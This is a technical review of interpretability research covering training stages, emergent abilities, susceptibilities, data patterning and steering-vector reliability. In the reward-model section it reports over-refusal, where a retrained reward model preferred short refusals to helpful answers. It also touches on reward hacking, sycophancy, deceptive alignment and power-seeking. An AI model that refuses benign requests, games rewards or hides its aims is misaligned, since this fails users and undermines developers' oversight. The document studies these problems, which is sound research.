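SLT has so far added little to predictions of when grokking will happen. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 small networks on modular addition, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada tested a hypothesis borrowed from chemistry, that the delay between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The relationship had the expected sign but was weak. Carroll and colleagues also note that their simple trade-off does not cover grokking, in which the network moves to a simpler solution with about the same loss.

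Averages can hide sharp changes too. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each within 100 steps, at times spread evenly over 100,000 steps. Each skill arrives suddenly, but because the model learns roughly one skill at a time, the total loss falls in almost a straight line. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that real training is often like this.

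Their method, POLCA, splits the loss in two ways. It follows each training example separately, and it divides each change in that example's loss among directions in the space of parameters. If the parameters move by Δθ between two checkpoints, the part of the change in loss on example x that belongs to direction b is approximately

(b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ)

plus a correction for curvature. The researchers choose directions in which the loss curves most sharply at some checkpoint. For each direction, they then group the examples whose losses change in similar ways over training.

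In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but only POLCA also picked out the examples that involve carrying a digit. POLCA also found interpretable groups in a model trained on English. Its formula for locating a breakthrough finds the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so the formula cannot establish on its own that a change was sudden.

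Other researchers track features during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn one shared set of features for several networks. Here the networks are checkpoints of the same model, taken after, for example, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to correct answers on a grammatical task at each checkpoint, then compare these contributions. This can distinguish a new feature from one that was already present but had little influence, which a sparse autoencoder trained only on the finished model could not do.

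### Tasks with known parts

Several recent studies use artificial tasks because, in natural language, it is hard to know which skills a model needs and therefore what each stage consists of. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a transformer with about two million parameters on a game in which potions transform stones. The game has 108 possible stones, but each round uses only eight. In one version, the researchers withheld every example of one pair of potions, which split the eight stones into two unconnected halves. The model had to work out what the missing potions did.

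A correct answer has to be one of the eight stones (A), in the correct half (B), and the right stone within that half (C). The overall accuracy is therefore

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A model that has learned only the first part should be right about 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the time. Saha and colleagues found that the model learned this part by about epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). By about epoch 240 it could find the right stone within a half, but it still chose the half at chance, so its accuracy was about one half. It learned to choose the correct half last, by about epoch 320. Each plateau in accuracy corresponded to a skill that the model still lacked. The model could learn in this surprising order because the stones' reward values indicate which ones are neighbours, so it could narrow down the answer without knowing how the halves fit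 together.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied how attention heads come to specialise. In their task, the next token depended on the previous twelve, which were divided into three groups of decreasing importance. In a single-layer transformer with three heads, all the heads first attended to the most important group, although each could have taken a different group from the start. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each had its own. When the researchers made the groups equally important, the model learned one group and then the other two together, in two stages instead of three. Smaller training sets also reduced the number of stages. The data therefore partly determine how many stages a model goes through and how distinct they are.

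*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) reports the most exact match between theory and observation. Parley generated sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels of hidden structure. Even with only one shape of sentence tree, the grammar allows about 10¹⁶ sentences, far too many to memorise. From the grammar, Parley calculated the loss a model would have if it used only the last few tokens, and the lower losses it could reach as it inferred more of the hidden structure. The transformers' loss curves had plateaus at the calculated values, and probes confirmed that a particular hidden variable appeared in the activations at each stage. This is strong evidence that discrete stages can be real, although a grammar built in layers makes them more likely.

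### Sharp changes and the choice of metric

A separate dispute is over whether sudden gains in ability come from how researchers measure them. It began with comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from small models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might be a mirage caused by all-or-nothing metrics, as recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

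To see how this could happen, suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
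| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Accuracy on each token can improve steadily while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply, so a jump in the score doesn't require a sudden change inside the model.

Smooth metrics can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to using the Brier score, the sum of squared errors in the probabilities, on multiple-choice questions. Imagine a model that always gives option A a probability of 70% and each of three other options 10%. If the correct answers are evenly spread, its average Brier score is 1.02. A model that always gives each option 25% gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.75, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. The paper concludes that some abilities do appear once the training loss falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping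 point remains when continuous metrics are used. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is then also about whether a metric reflects mastery of the task, not only whether it is continuous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability that improves smoothly on a finer metric should still count as emergent.

The evidence that induction heads form suddenly holds up fairly well against this criticism. Olsson and colleagues measured their formation with differences in loss and with attention scores, neither of which is all-or-nothing, and the result did not depend on comparing the 50th and 500th tokens. But how sudden the change looks does depend on the scale used for time. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a small part of a long training run, but it doubles the amount of data the model has seen. Hoogland and colleagues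 also found that the heads in their model had begun to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The circuit may therefore form gradually and affect behaviour only when it is nearly complete.

The method for detecting transitions can matter as much as the metric. Lakkapragada repeated the free-energy test on 60 very small networks, counting a transition whenever the smoothed loss fell by at least a tenth of its total decrease. The relationship between delay and free energy appeared to be the opposite of the one found for grokking. With a cruder detection method and no smoothing, the relationship reversed again.

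### The same ability in different parts

A model's internal structure can also change while its behaviour stays the same. The model that Wang and colleagues studied predicted some common sequences using first-layer heads at step 8,500 and second-layer heads by step 50,000. One first-layer head changed roles completely. Ablating it late in training damaged bracket matching, while ablating it earlier had damaged a different set of predictions.

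Olsson and colleagues warn that the mechanism behind in-context learning may also change after the window, even though the score stays constant. As the model gets better at predicting the 50th token, maintaining the same advantage at the 500th becomes harder and may require new mechanisms. Their case that induction heads account for most in-context learning is therefore stronger for the window itself than for the end of training. A circuit traced at one checkpoint may no longer be the one the model uses at a later checkpoint, even if the model passes the same tests.

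## Linking training data to internal structure

A series of checkpoints can show when a structure forms, but not which training data it depends on. Changing the data, retraining and comparing the two networks would test this directly, but doing so for every training example takes far too much compute. Susceptibilities estimate the answer from a single trained network. A susceptibility is the rate at which a measured property of the posterior changes when the training data distribution shifts slightly. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an external field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure as a tool for interpreting language models.

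### Why no retraining is needed

Let q be the original training distribution and q′ another one, such as computer code or a single token in its context. Suppose a small share h of the training data comes from q′ instead of q. The loss at parameters w then changes from L(w) to L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q.

Next, choose a quantity f(w) to measure, such as the loss on a benchmark, and let μ be its average over the posterior. Adding the new data multiplies the posterior weight of each setting w by e^(−nβhΔL(w)), where n is the number of examples and β the inverse temperature. Settings that do relatively well on q′ gain weight and the others lose it. The new average is therefore

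μ(h) = ⟨f e^(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨e^(−nβhΔL)⟩

where the angle brackets are averages over the *original* posterior. Differentiating this fraction at h = 0 gives

dμ/dh = −nβ ( ⟨f ΔL⟩ − ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩ )

The expression in parentheses is the covariance of f and ΔL. Baker and colleagues divide by nβ to define the susceptibility:

χ = (1/nβ) dμ/dh = −Cov(f, ΔL)

Every term on the right-hand side refers to the network as already trained. A researcher can use SGLD to draw samples near the trained parameters, as when estimating the LLC, record f and ΔL at each sample, and compute their covariance.

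For example, suppose four samples have f = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with ΔL = −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The covariance is 0.25, so χ = −0.25. If nβh = 1, the formula predicts that the average of f will fall from 2.5 to 2.25, and exact reweighting gives 2.253. If the shift is ten times as large, the formula predicts an average of 0, which is below all four values, while the exact answer is about 1.16. The formula is reliable only for small shifts, but experiments that change training data often make large ones.

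Baker and colleagues study one part of a network by letting f be the increase in loss when only that part's weights vary. The average of f is proportional to the estimate of the part's refined LLC, so the susceptibility indicates how that LLC would respond to a change in the data.

The sign is also meaningful once the average over tokens is subtracted. If the value for an attention head and a token is negative, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict the token. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely, which they call "suppression".

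### The relation to influence functions

Statisticians have long asked a similar question about predictions: how would the loss on a test example change if one training example counted for slightly more? The classical influence function answers it with

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ℓ is the loss on the training example, f the loss on the test example, and H the Hessian of the total training loss. The formula requires H to have an inverse, which it lacks if the loss is flat in some direction. With the loss u⁴, for instance, H is zero at the minimum and the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of H.

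*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses −Cov(f, ℓ) instead. For regular models, this agrees with the classical formula to leading order. For example, with one parameter w and a total loss of (a/2)w², H = a and the posterior is roughly normal with variance 1/a. If f and ℓ have slopes s and g at the minimum, their covariance is about sg/a, matching the inverse-Hessian result. For a loss of u⁴, the classical formula fails, but the covariance still exists because the posterior has finite variance.

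Bayesian influence functions are thus susceptibilities in which f is the loss on a test example. When f is defined for an attention head instead, the same calculation links the training data to that head.

The covariance method also has practical advantages, but it doesn't always need less computation. Kreer and colleagues compared it with EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian. EK-FAC applies only to certain types of layer and needs a large initial computation, which grows with the cube of a layer's width. The covariance method skips this step but must compute the loss on every example at every sample. It is more efficient for a few queries or for the influence of individual tokens, while EK-FAC is better for many queries about whole texts. In tests that predicted the results of actual retraining, the covariance method matched the best classical methods. On Pythia-2.8B, a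 language model with 2.8 billion parameters, it also linked tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three".

### Patterns in small language models

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on the three-million-parameter transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into developmental stages. They computed a susceptibility for each of its 16 heads on many thousands of tokens, arranged the results in one matrix per layer, and applied principal component analysis.

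The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was similar for all heads and mainly separated the ends of words from their beginnings. The second component separated the induction circuit from the rest of the model. Its loadings were positive for the two induction heads and the three first-layer heads that work with them, and negative for all the others. In the data, it contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The same division of heads appeared in all four models trained from different random seeds.

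This is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about circuits, since the method was given no information about which heads belonged together. But the second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other. It would have been hard to know that such a small component mattered without an earlier ablation study of the same model. The susceptibilities also correlated very little with the change in loss from ablating a head. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure adds information, but it also means that a large susceptibility does not establish that a head matters for a prediction in the usual causal sense.

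Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, and found many more patterns. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 types of text and represented each as a vector of susceptibilities, one per attention head. They then searched for clusters, groups of vectors with many close neighbours inside the group and few outside, and found 510. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers checked the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

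The clusters reflect what a token does in its context as well as which token it is. An asterisk falls into one cluster when it means multiplication and another when it marks text for emphasis. Conversely, the letters "h", "u", "y", "o" and "w" share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters contain prepositions, the months and seasons, or the names of closing HTML tags. Most are fairly low-level patterns of grammar and formatting, as one might expect from such a small model. The search excluded the dense central mass of points, so the clusters do not cover every token.

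Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders by looking for features that were unusually active on the tokens of one cluster but not on those of others. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters, or 50.8%. This supports the clusters, because autoencoders learn from activations, while susceptibilities come from changes to the weights. But the autoencoders were trained on a different model, Pythia-70M, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the figure. Several features can also be active on a token at once, while each token belongs to at most one cluster.

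They also offer a theory of why clusters form. The probabilities of every next token after every context can be written as a large matrix. Singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into patterns, which they call modes. Apart from a constant, a token's susceptibility vector is the sum of the model's responses to these modes, each weighted by how much the mode explains why that token follows its context. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar vectors. Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural language, so researchers cannot compute the modes and check this directly.

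The patterns seem to persist in larger models. Tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster also tended to be neighbours in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, while randomly chosen groups did not. However, searching those models from scratch produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the method is probably missing some. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances between vectors are noisier in larger models.

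A harder test of susceptibilities is whether they can predict which data will help a model learn. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16 × 16 grids. The share of filled cells varied, but a connected path of them always ran from bottom to top. The researchers measured the part of the susceptibility that came from critical cells, those that had to be filled for a path to exist, and predicted that the model would learn the rule more easily from sparser grids. When they retrained it with more of the sparse grids, it learned more quickly to produce connected paths, and with more of the dense grids it learned more slowly. They also found that, in a second network, which predicted the motion of colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network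 learned to handle collisions.

### From measurement to intervention

Wang and Murfet's method, patterning, starts from a desired change in a network's internal structure and calculates how to change the training data to produce it.

Let dμ be a list of changes in several measured quantities, and dh a list of changes in the weights of different training data. If the matrix χ contains a susceptibility for every combination of the two, then for small changes

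dμ = χ dh

up to a constant factor. There are usually far more training examples than measured quantities, so many choices of dh would produce the same dμ. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse χ† selects the one with the smallest sum of squares:

dh = χ† dμ

Suppose there are two heads and three kinds of data. The first head has susceptibilities of 2, 0 and 1 to the three kinds, and the second has 0, 1 and 0. Increasing the weight of the first kind of data by 0.5 would raise the first head's measure by 1 and leave the second's unchanged. The pseudo-inverse gives increases of 0.4, 0 and 0.2, which have the same effect, since 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1, but a slightly smaller sum of squares (0.2 rather than 0.25).

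Some targets are difficult or impossible to reach. If a combination of measurements responds only weakly to the data, the formula gives a large reweighting, and the linear approximation may fail for a change that size. If the combination doesn't respond at all, no reweighting can alter it.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter transformer. Because the second principal component already linked this circuit to repeated sequences, the formula reduced to reweighting tokens by their score on that component. They weighted the tokens with the strongest induction scores at zero, one, two or four times the usual amount, training four models at each weight.

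With a weight of zero on the induction tokens, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and matched prefixes more strongly. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. Removing the induction tokens also changed the heads' susceptibilities to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words, so the intervention was not perfectly selective. All the altered weightings gave a higher loss on the original data than normal training did.

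The experiment is a useful check because the researchers obtained the weights from measurements on the model's heads. The result itself is unsurprising, since a model trained without repeated sequences has no examples from which to learn to repeat them, and someone who understood induction heads could have chosen similar data by hand. Computing enough susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, and they suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities.

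### Choosing between two rules

Their other main experiment is closer to the safety problem, in which networks with equal training loss behave differently on other inputs. They trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but was wrongly nested, such as "))((". A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

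Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the theory implies that the one with the lower LLC has the advantage. Wang and Murfet tried to shift this balance. They computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in three models that mostly checked nesting and three that mostly counted. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudo-inverse weights each sequence by the difference between its effects on the two LLCs. They looked at the sequences with large differences, described them in general terms, and generated many more of two kinds:

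- "almost nested" sequences, which would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end, to raise the LLC of the nesting rule
- "almost equal" sequences, whose numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two and in which closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones, to raise the LLC of the counting rule

Both rules correctly reject all of these sequences, so the new examples did not directly train the models to give either rule's answer on the test. The researchers trained 100 models on each version of the data. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the omitted sequences. A model scores 1 if it rejects them all.

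| Training data | Measured change in LLC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. The second moved accuracy in the intended direction, but it did so by making the nesting rule simpler rather than by making the counting rule more complex, as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation.

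Training still shifted toward the rule whose relative LLC had fallen, so both interventions fit the theory's claim that simplicity decides between solutions with equal loss. The interventions give weaker support to susceptibilities as a tool for predicting the effect of new data, since one of the two predictions about the LLC was wrong. The researchers also wrote the generating procedures themselves after reading examples, instead of applying the calculated weights directly. They eliminated the correct rule completely when they tried to suppress it, but only made it more common when they tried to promote it. They attribute this difference to "almost nested" sequences being much rarer in the original data, so that adding them had a larger effect.

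### Reducing bias in a reward model

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a model with nine billion parameters. Their subject was a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a chat model to produce better ones. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better. If the two scores are r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

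−log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻)) ]

which is small when the better response has a much higher score. In public datasets of this kind, the longer response is the preferred one 56–63% of the time. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length, and chat models trained with them learn to exploit it.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 74,508 such pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test that presents each answer in a short version, a longer one, and a longer one with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. The original model chose correctly in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, where guessing would score 50%.

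They computed how each training pair would affect the expected loss on the three kinds of comparison. The target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard, plus a smaller reduction on Normal. Each pair's weight was then

weight = 1 + α (χ† dμ)

with the strength α chosen by trial. For about 5% of pairs the weight was negative, and the researchers swapped the labels so that the model trained on the opposite preference. They also tried a finer target with 15 measurements, which treated five subject areas separately. The table shows percentages of correct choices, averaged over five training runs.

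| Test | Original data | Target with 3 measurements | Target with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the simpler target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0, so the gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model had become less sensitive to style but no better at judging content. The target also came from RM-Bench, which makes RM-Bench a favourable test. Scores fell under both targets on RewardBench 2, which is more independent, although the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

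The gains also varied by subject. Accuracy on Hard rose by 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for code. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the simpler target lowered accuracy on Easy from 96.3% to 52.2%. The reward model now often scored a short refusal above a helpful answer.

Because every weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter of them had swapped labels. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, Easy accuracy on such questions fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the overall gain on Hard remained. With the 15-measurement target, it fell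 by only 1.7 points without this correction. This is some of the most useful evidence in the study because the researchers traced an unwanted behaviour to specific data and confirmed the explanation by retraining.

### Baselines, transfer and cost

To test whether a simpler method would do as well, Wang and colleagues weighted pairs only by the difference in length between the two responses. In a single run, this raised Hard accuracy to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. The weighting had replaced a preference for long responses with one for short responses. They did not tune this baseline and acknowledge that a weaker version might have struck a better balance.

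They also compare their result with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features from a sparse autoencoder while the reward model runs. SteerRM needs no retraining, and its best reported gain on Hard is 13.2 points, though on a different model. Better data can achieve much more than either method. Another team's eight-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a far larger set of carefully selected pairs, scores 93.5% on Hard.

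The weights calculated for the nine-billion-parameter model also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2. With the simpler target, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the two-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different family. Developers may therefore be able to calculate weights on a small model and use them on a larger one from the same family. That would save computing time, since the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200s, recent Nvidia processors, and every new target requires another training run.

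The changes to the data were also far outside the range in which the linear formula should hold. Wang and colleagues use the formula as a guide to the direction of the change and choose its size by experiment. This approach is reasonable, but the theory does not explain why the method succeeds with changes this large.

### What a benchmark target leaves open

The target in the induction experiment was a change in particular attention heads, whereas for the reward model it was a set of benchmark losses, averaged over parameter settings near the trained ones. Wang and colleagues argue that such averages reflect how a model computes its scores as well as what the scores are. But they did not identify the mechanism behind the bias or check whether it was gone from the retrained model.

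The results by subject suggest that the retrained model's bias had not always disappeared. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the model was right in 52.2% of Easy comparisons and 89.1% of Hard ones, so the bias had reversed. On chat questions the two figures were almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%. This could mean that style no longer affected the model's judgments, or that new preferences for brevity offset the old one for length. Telling which is correct would require looking inside the model.

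It is also unclear how much the Bayesian approach contributed. Wang and colleagues say that patterning can be read as a form of data selection by influence functions, but they did not test whether weights from classical influence functions would have worked as well. They also mention *Infusion* (2026), in which another team used classical influence functions in reverse to edit training documents so as to induce chosen behaviours.

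The larger limitation for alignment is that the target has to be measurable. Style bias is unusually easy to measure because researchers can rewrite the same answer in different styles. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) to be harder because they are more entangled with signs of quality. A reward model is also only an intermediate step, and the researchers did not use theirs to train a chat model. Even the bracket task, where ordinary training performance could not separate the two rules, required models that followed each rule and a test to tell them apart. Developers worried about a model that only pretends to share their aims may lack both the comparison models and the test.

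Wang and Murfet hope eventually to set targets for a model's internal structure, for example that no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data. That would make a benchmark of the final behaviour unnecessary, but someone would still have to supply examples of the pattern and show that the measured responses are the ones that produce deceptive behaviour.

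## Does successful steering show how a model represents a concept?

Representation engineering relies on inferring how a model represents a concept from what steers its behavior. A researcher extracts a direction for a concept such as honesty and adds it to the model's activations. If the model then behaves more honestly, the researcher concludes that the model itself uses this direction to represent honesty.

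Successful steering shows how a model represents a concept only if four assumptions hold, and researchers have found exceptions to each. The vector has to change the behaviour reliably, not only on average. The change has to come from the concept rather than from something else that differed between the examples used to compute the vector. The vector also has to work through the same route that the model uses on ordinary inputs. The concept has to correspond to a single direction, so that a very different vector would not work equally well.

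### Variation between inputs

The early steering experiments mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, instead measured the effect on each input. They applied contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait or behaviour. Their models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and recorded

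m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

Steerability here is the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven values of m. Averaging the slopes can hide questions on which steering backfires. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is still 1.

Some of the real results were close to this. Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the concept or its examples than on the model.

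Some of the variation came from the format of the answers. Suppose the corrigible answer is option B in every example used to extract a corrigibility vector. The difference of means will then include whatever distinguishes B from A, and adding the vector will raise the score on any test with the same layout, even if the vector contains nothing about corrigibility. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters to prevent this. Even so, their vector for one kind of corrigibility worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when the matching answer was A. Many vectors also worked better when the matching answer was "Yes" than "No". In some datasets, the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" together explained a large share of the variation between questions. Balanced examples therefore don't guarantee that a vector's effect depends only on the concept.

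The vectors usually still worked when the researchers added an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is inconvenient because developers mostly want to use steering to produce behaviour that a model does not already show.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the prompts in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). All seven produced vectors that helped on average, but their effects varied widely and often pushed individual inputs the wrong way, so the choice of prompts does not seem to be the main problem. Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated. Braun and colleagues conclude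 that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

### Traits, tasks and combinations

Most studies test a few traits, one at a time. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For each vector, they searched for the layer and steering strength that expressed the style most strongly while keeping the text coherent. A language model judged both style and coherence.

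Even with this tuning, some styles hardly appeared or came with incoherent text. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to produce in both models, while rhyme, screenplays and conditional sentences were among the hardest. The researchers suggest that steering works best for styles that models already use often and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the method adds the same vector at every token.

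Many vectors became less effective when the researchers moved from short general questions to summaries and emails. Second-person narration, for example, transferred poorly in both models, although tweet style became more pronounced. The two settings used different judges and scales, so some of these changes may not reflect the models' behaviour.

Combining vectors was harder still. Using two at once lowered the average score for each style by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. An earlier study, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), had also found that merging several behaviours into one vector largely failed, but that adding the vectors at different places in the model was promising. When Subbiah and colleagues added two vectors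 at different layers, coherence fell to 41 out of 100 in Qwen and 48 in Llama, below their threshold of 75.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour can also just ask it. To compare the options, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for two Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

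3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which penalises any weakness heavily. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

A separate test measures how well each method detects passages that contain the concept. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
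| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edit to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trained low-rank change to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

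Prompting worked far better than every steering vector, even though the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting improved a lot and ReFT-r1 did not.

The table also separates reading from control more sharply than Zou and colleagues did. The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the probe was less than half as good at steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

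The poor result for SAEs may be due more to the labels than to the features. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels often describe particular tokens rather than more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark.

The models in these reliability studies and benchmarks have at most 14 billion parameters. Failure rates might be higher in frontier models, or they might be lower because those models' concepts may be cleaner. But prompting is likely to become more effective as models get better at following instructions.

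### When a vector works for the wrong reason

Even reliable steering would not show what a vector represents, because concepts are correlated. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems' goals or actions, and of 0.81 between coordination and corrigibility. When the researchers fixed the steering strength for one trait and varied the strength for a correlated trait, the share of responses showing the first trait still changed. The standard deviation of that share averaged 0.142 with a baseline method and 0.084 with the paper's method, which makes the vectors orthogonal. A vector extracted for power-seeking might therefore work partly because it also captures coordination.

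A vector that merely disrupts the model may also appear to work if the target behaviour is a kind of failure, such as hallucination or low accuracy. In AxBench, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method, and in the earlier layers it eventually made the concept itself less noticeable too. Results from Panickssery and colleagues show how to distinguish some of these cases. Subtracting their sycophancy vector moved the probability of the sycophantic answer closer to 0.5, as answering at random would, but adding their corrigibility vector moved the probability of the corrigible answer well away from 0.5, which random answers cannot explain. Another useful control is a random vector of the same length, which Li and colleagues included.

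A subtler problem is that an intervention may use a route that the model never uses itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input x. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

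Suppose a researcher patches the network along a single direction v, replacing only that component of the activation with its value from another input:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

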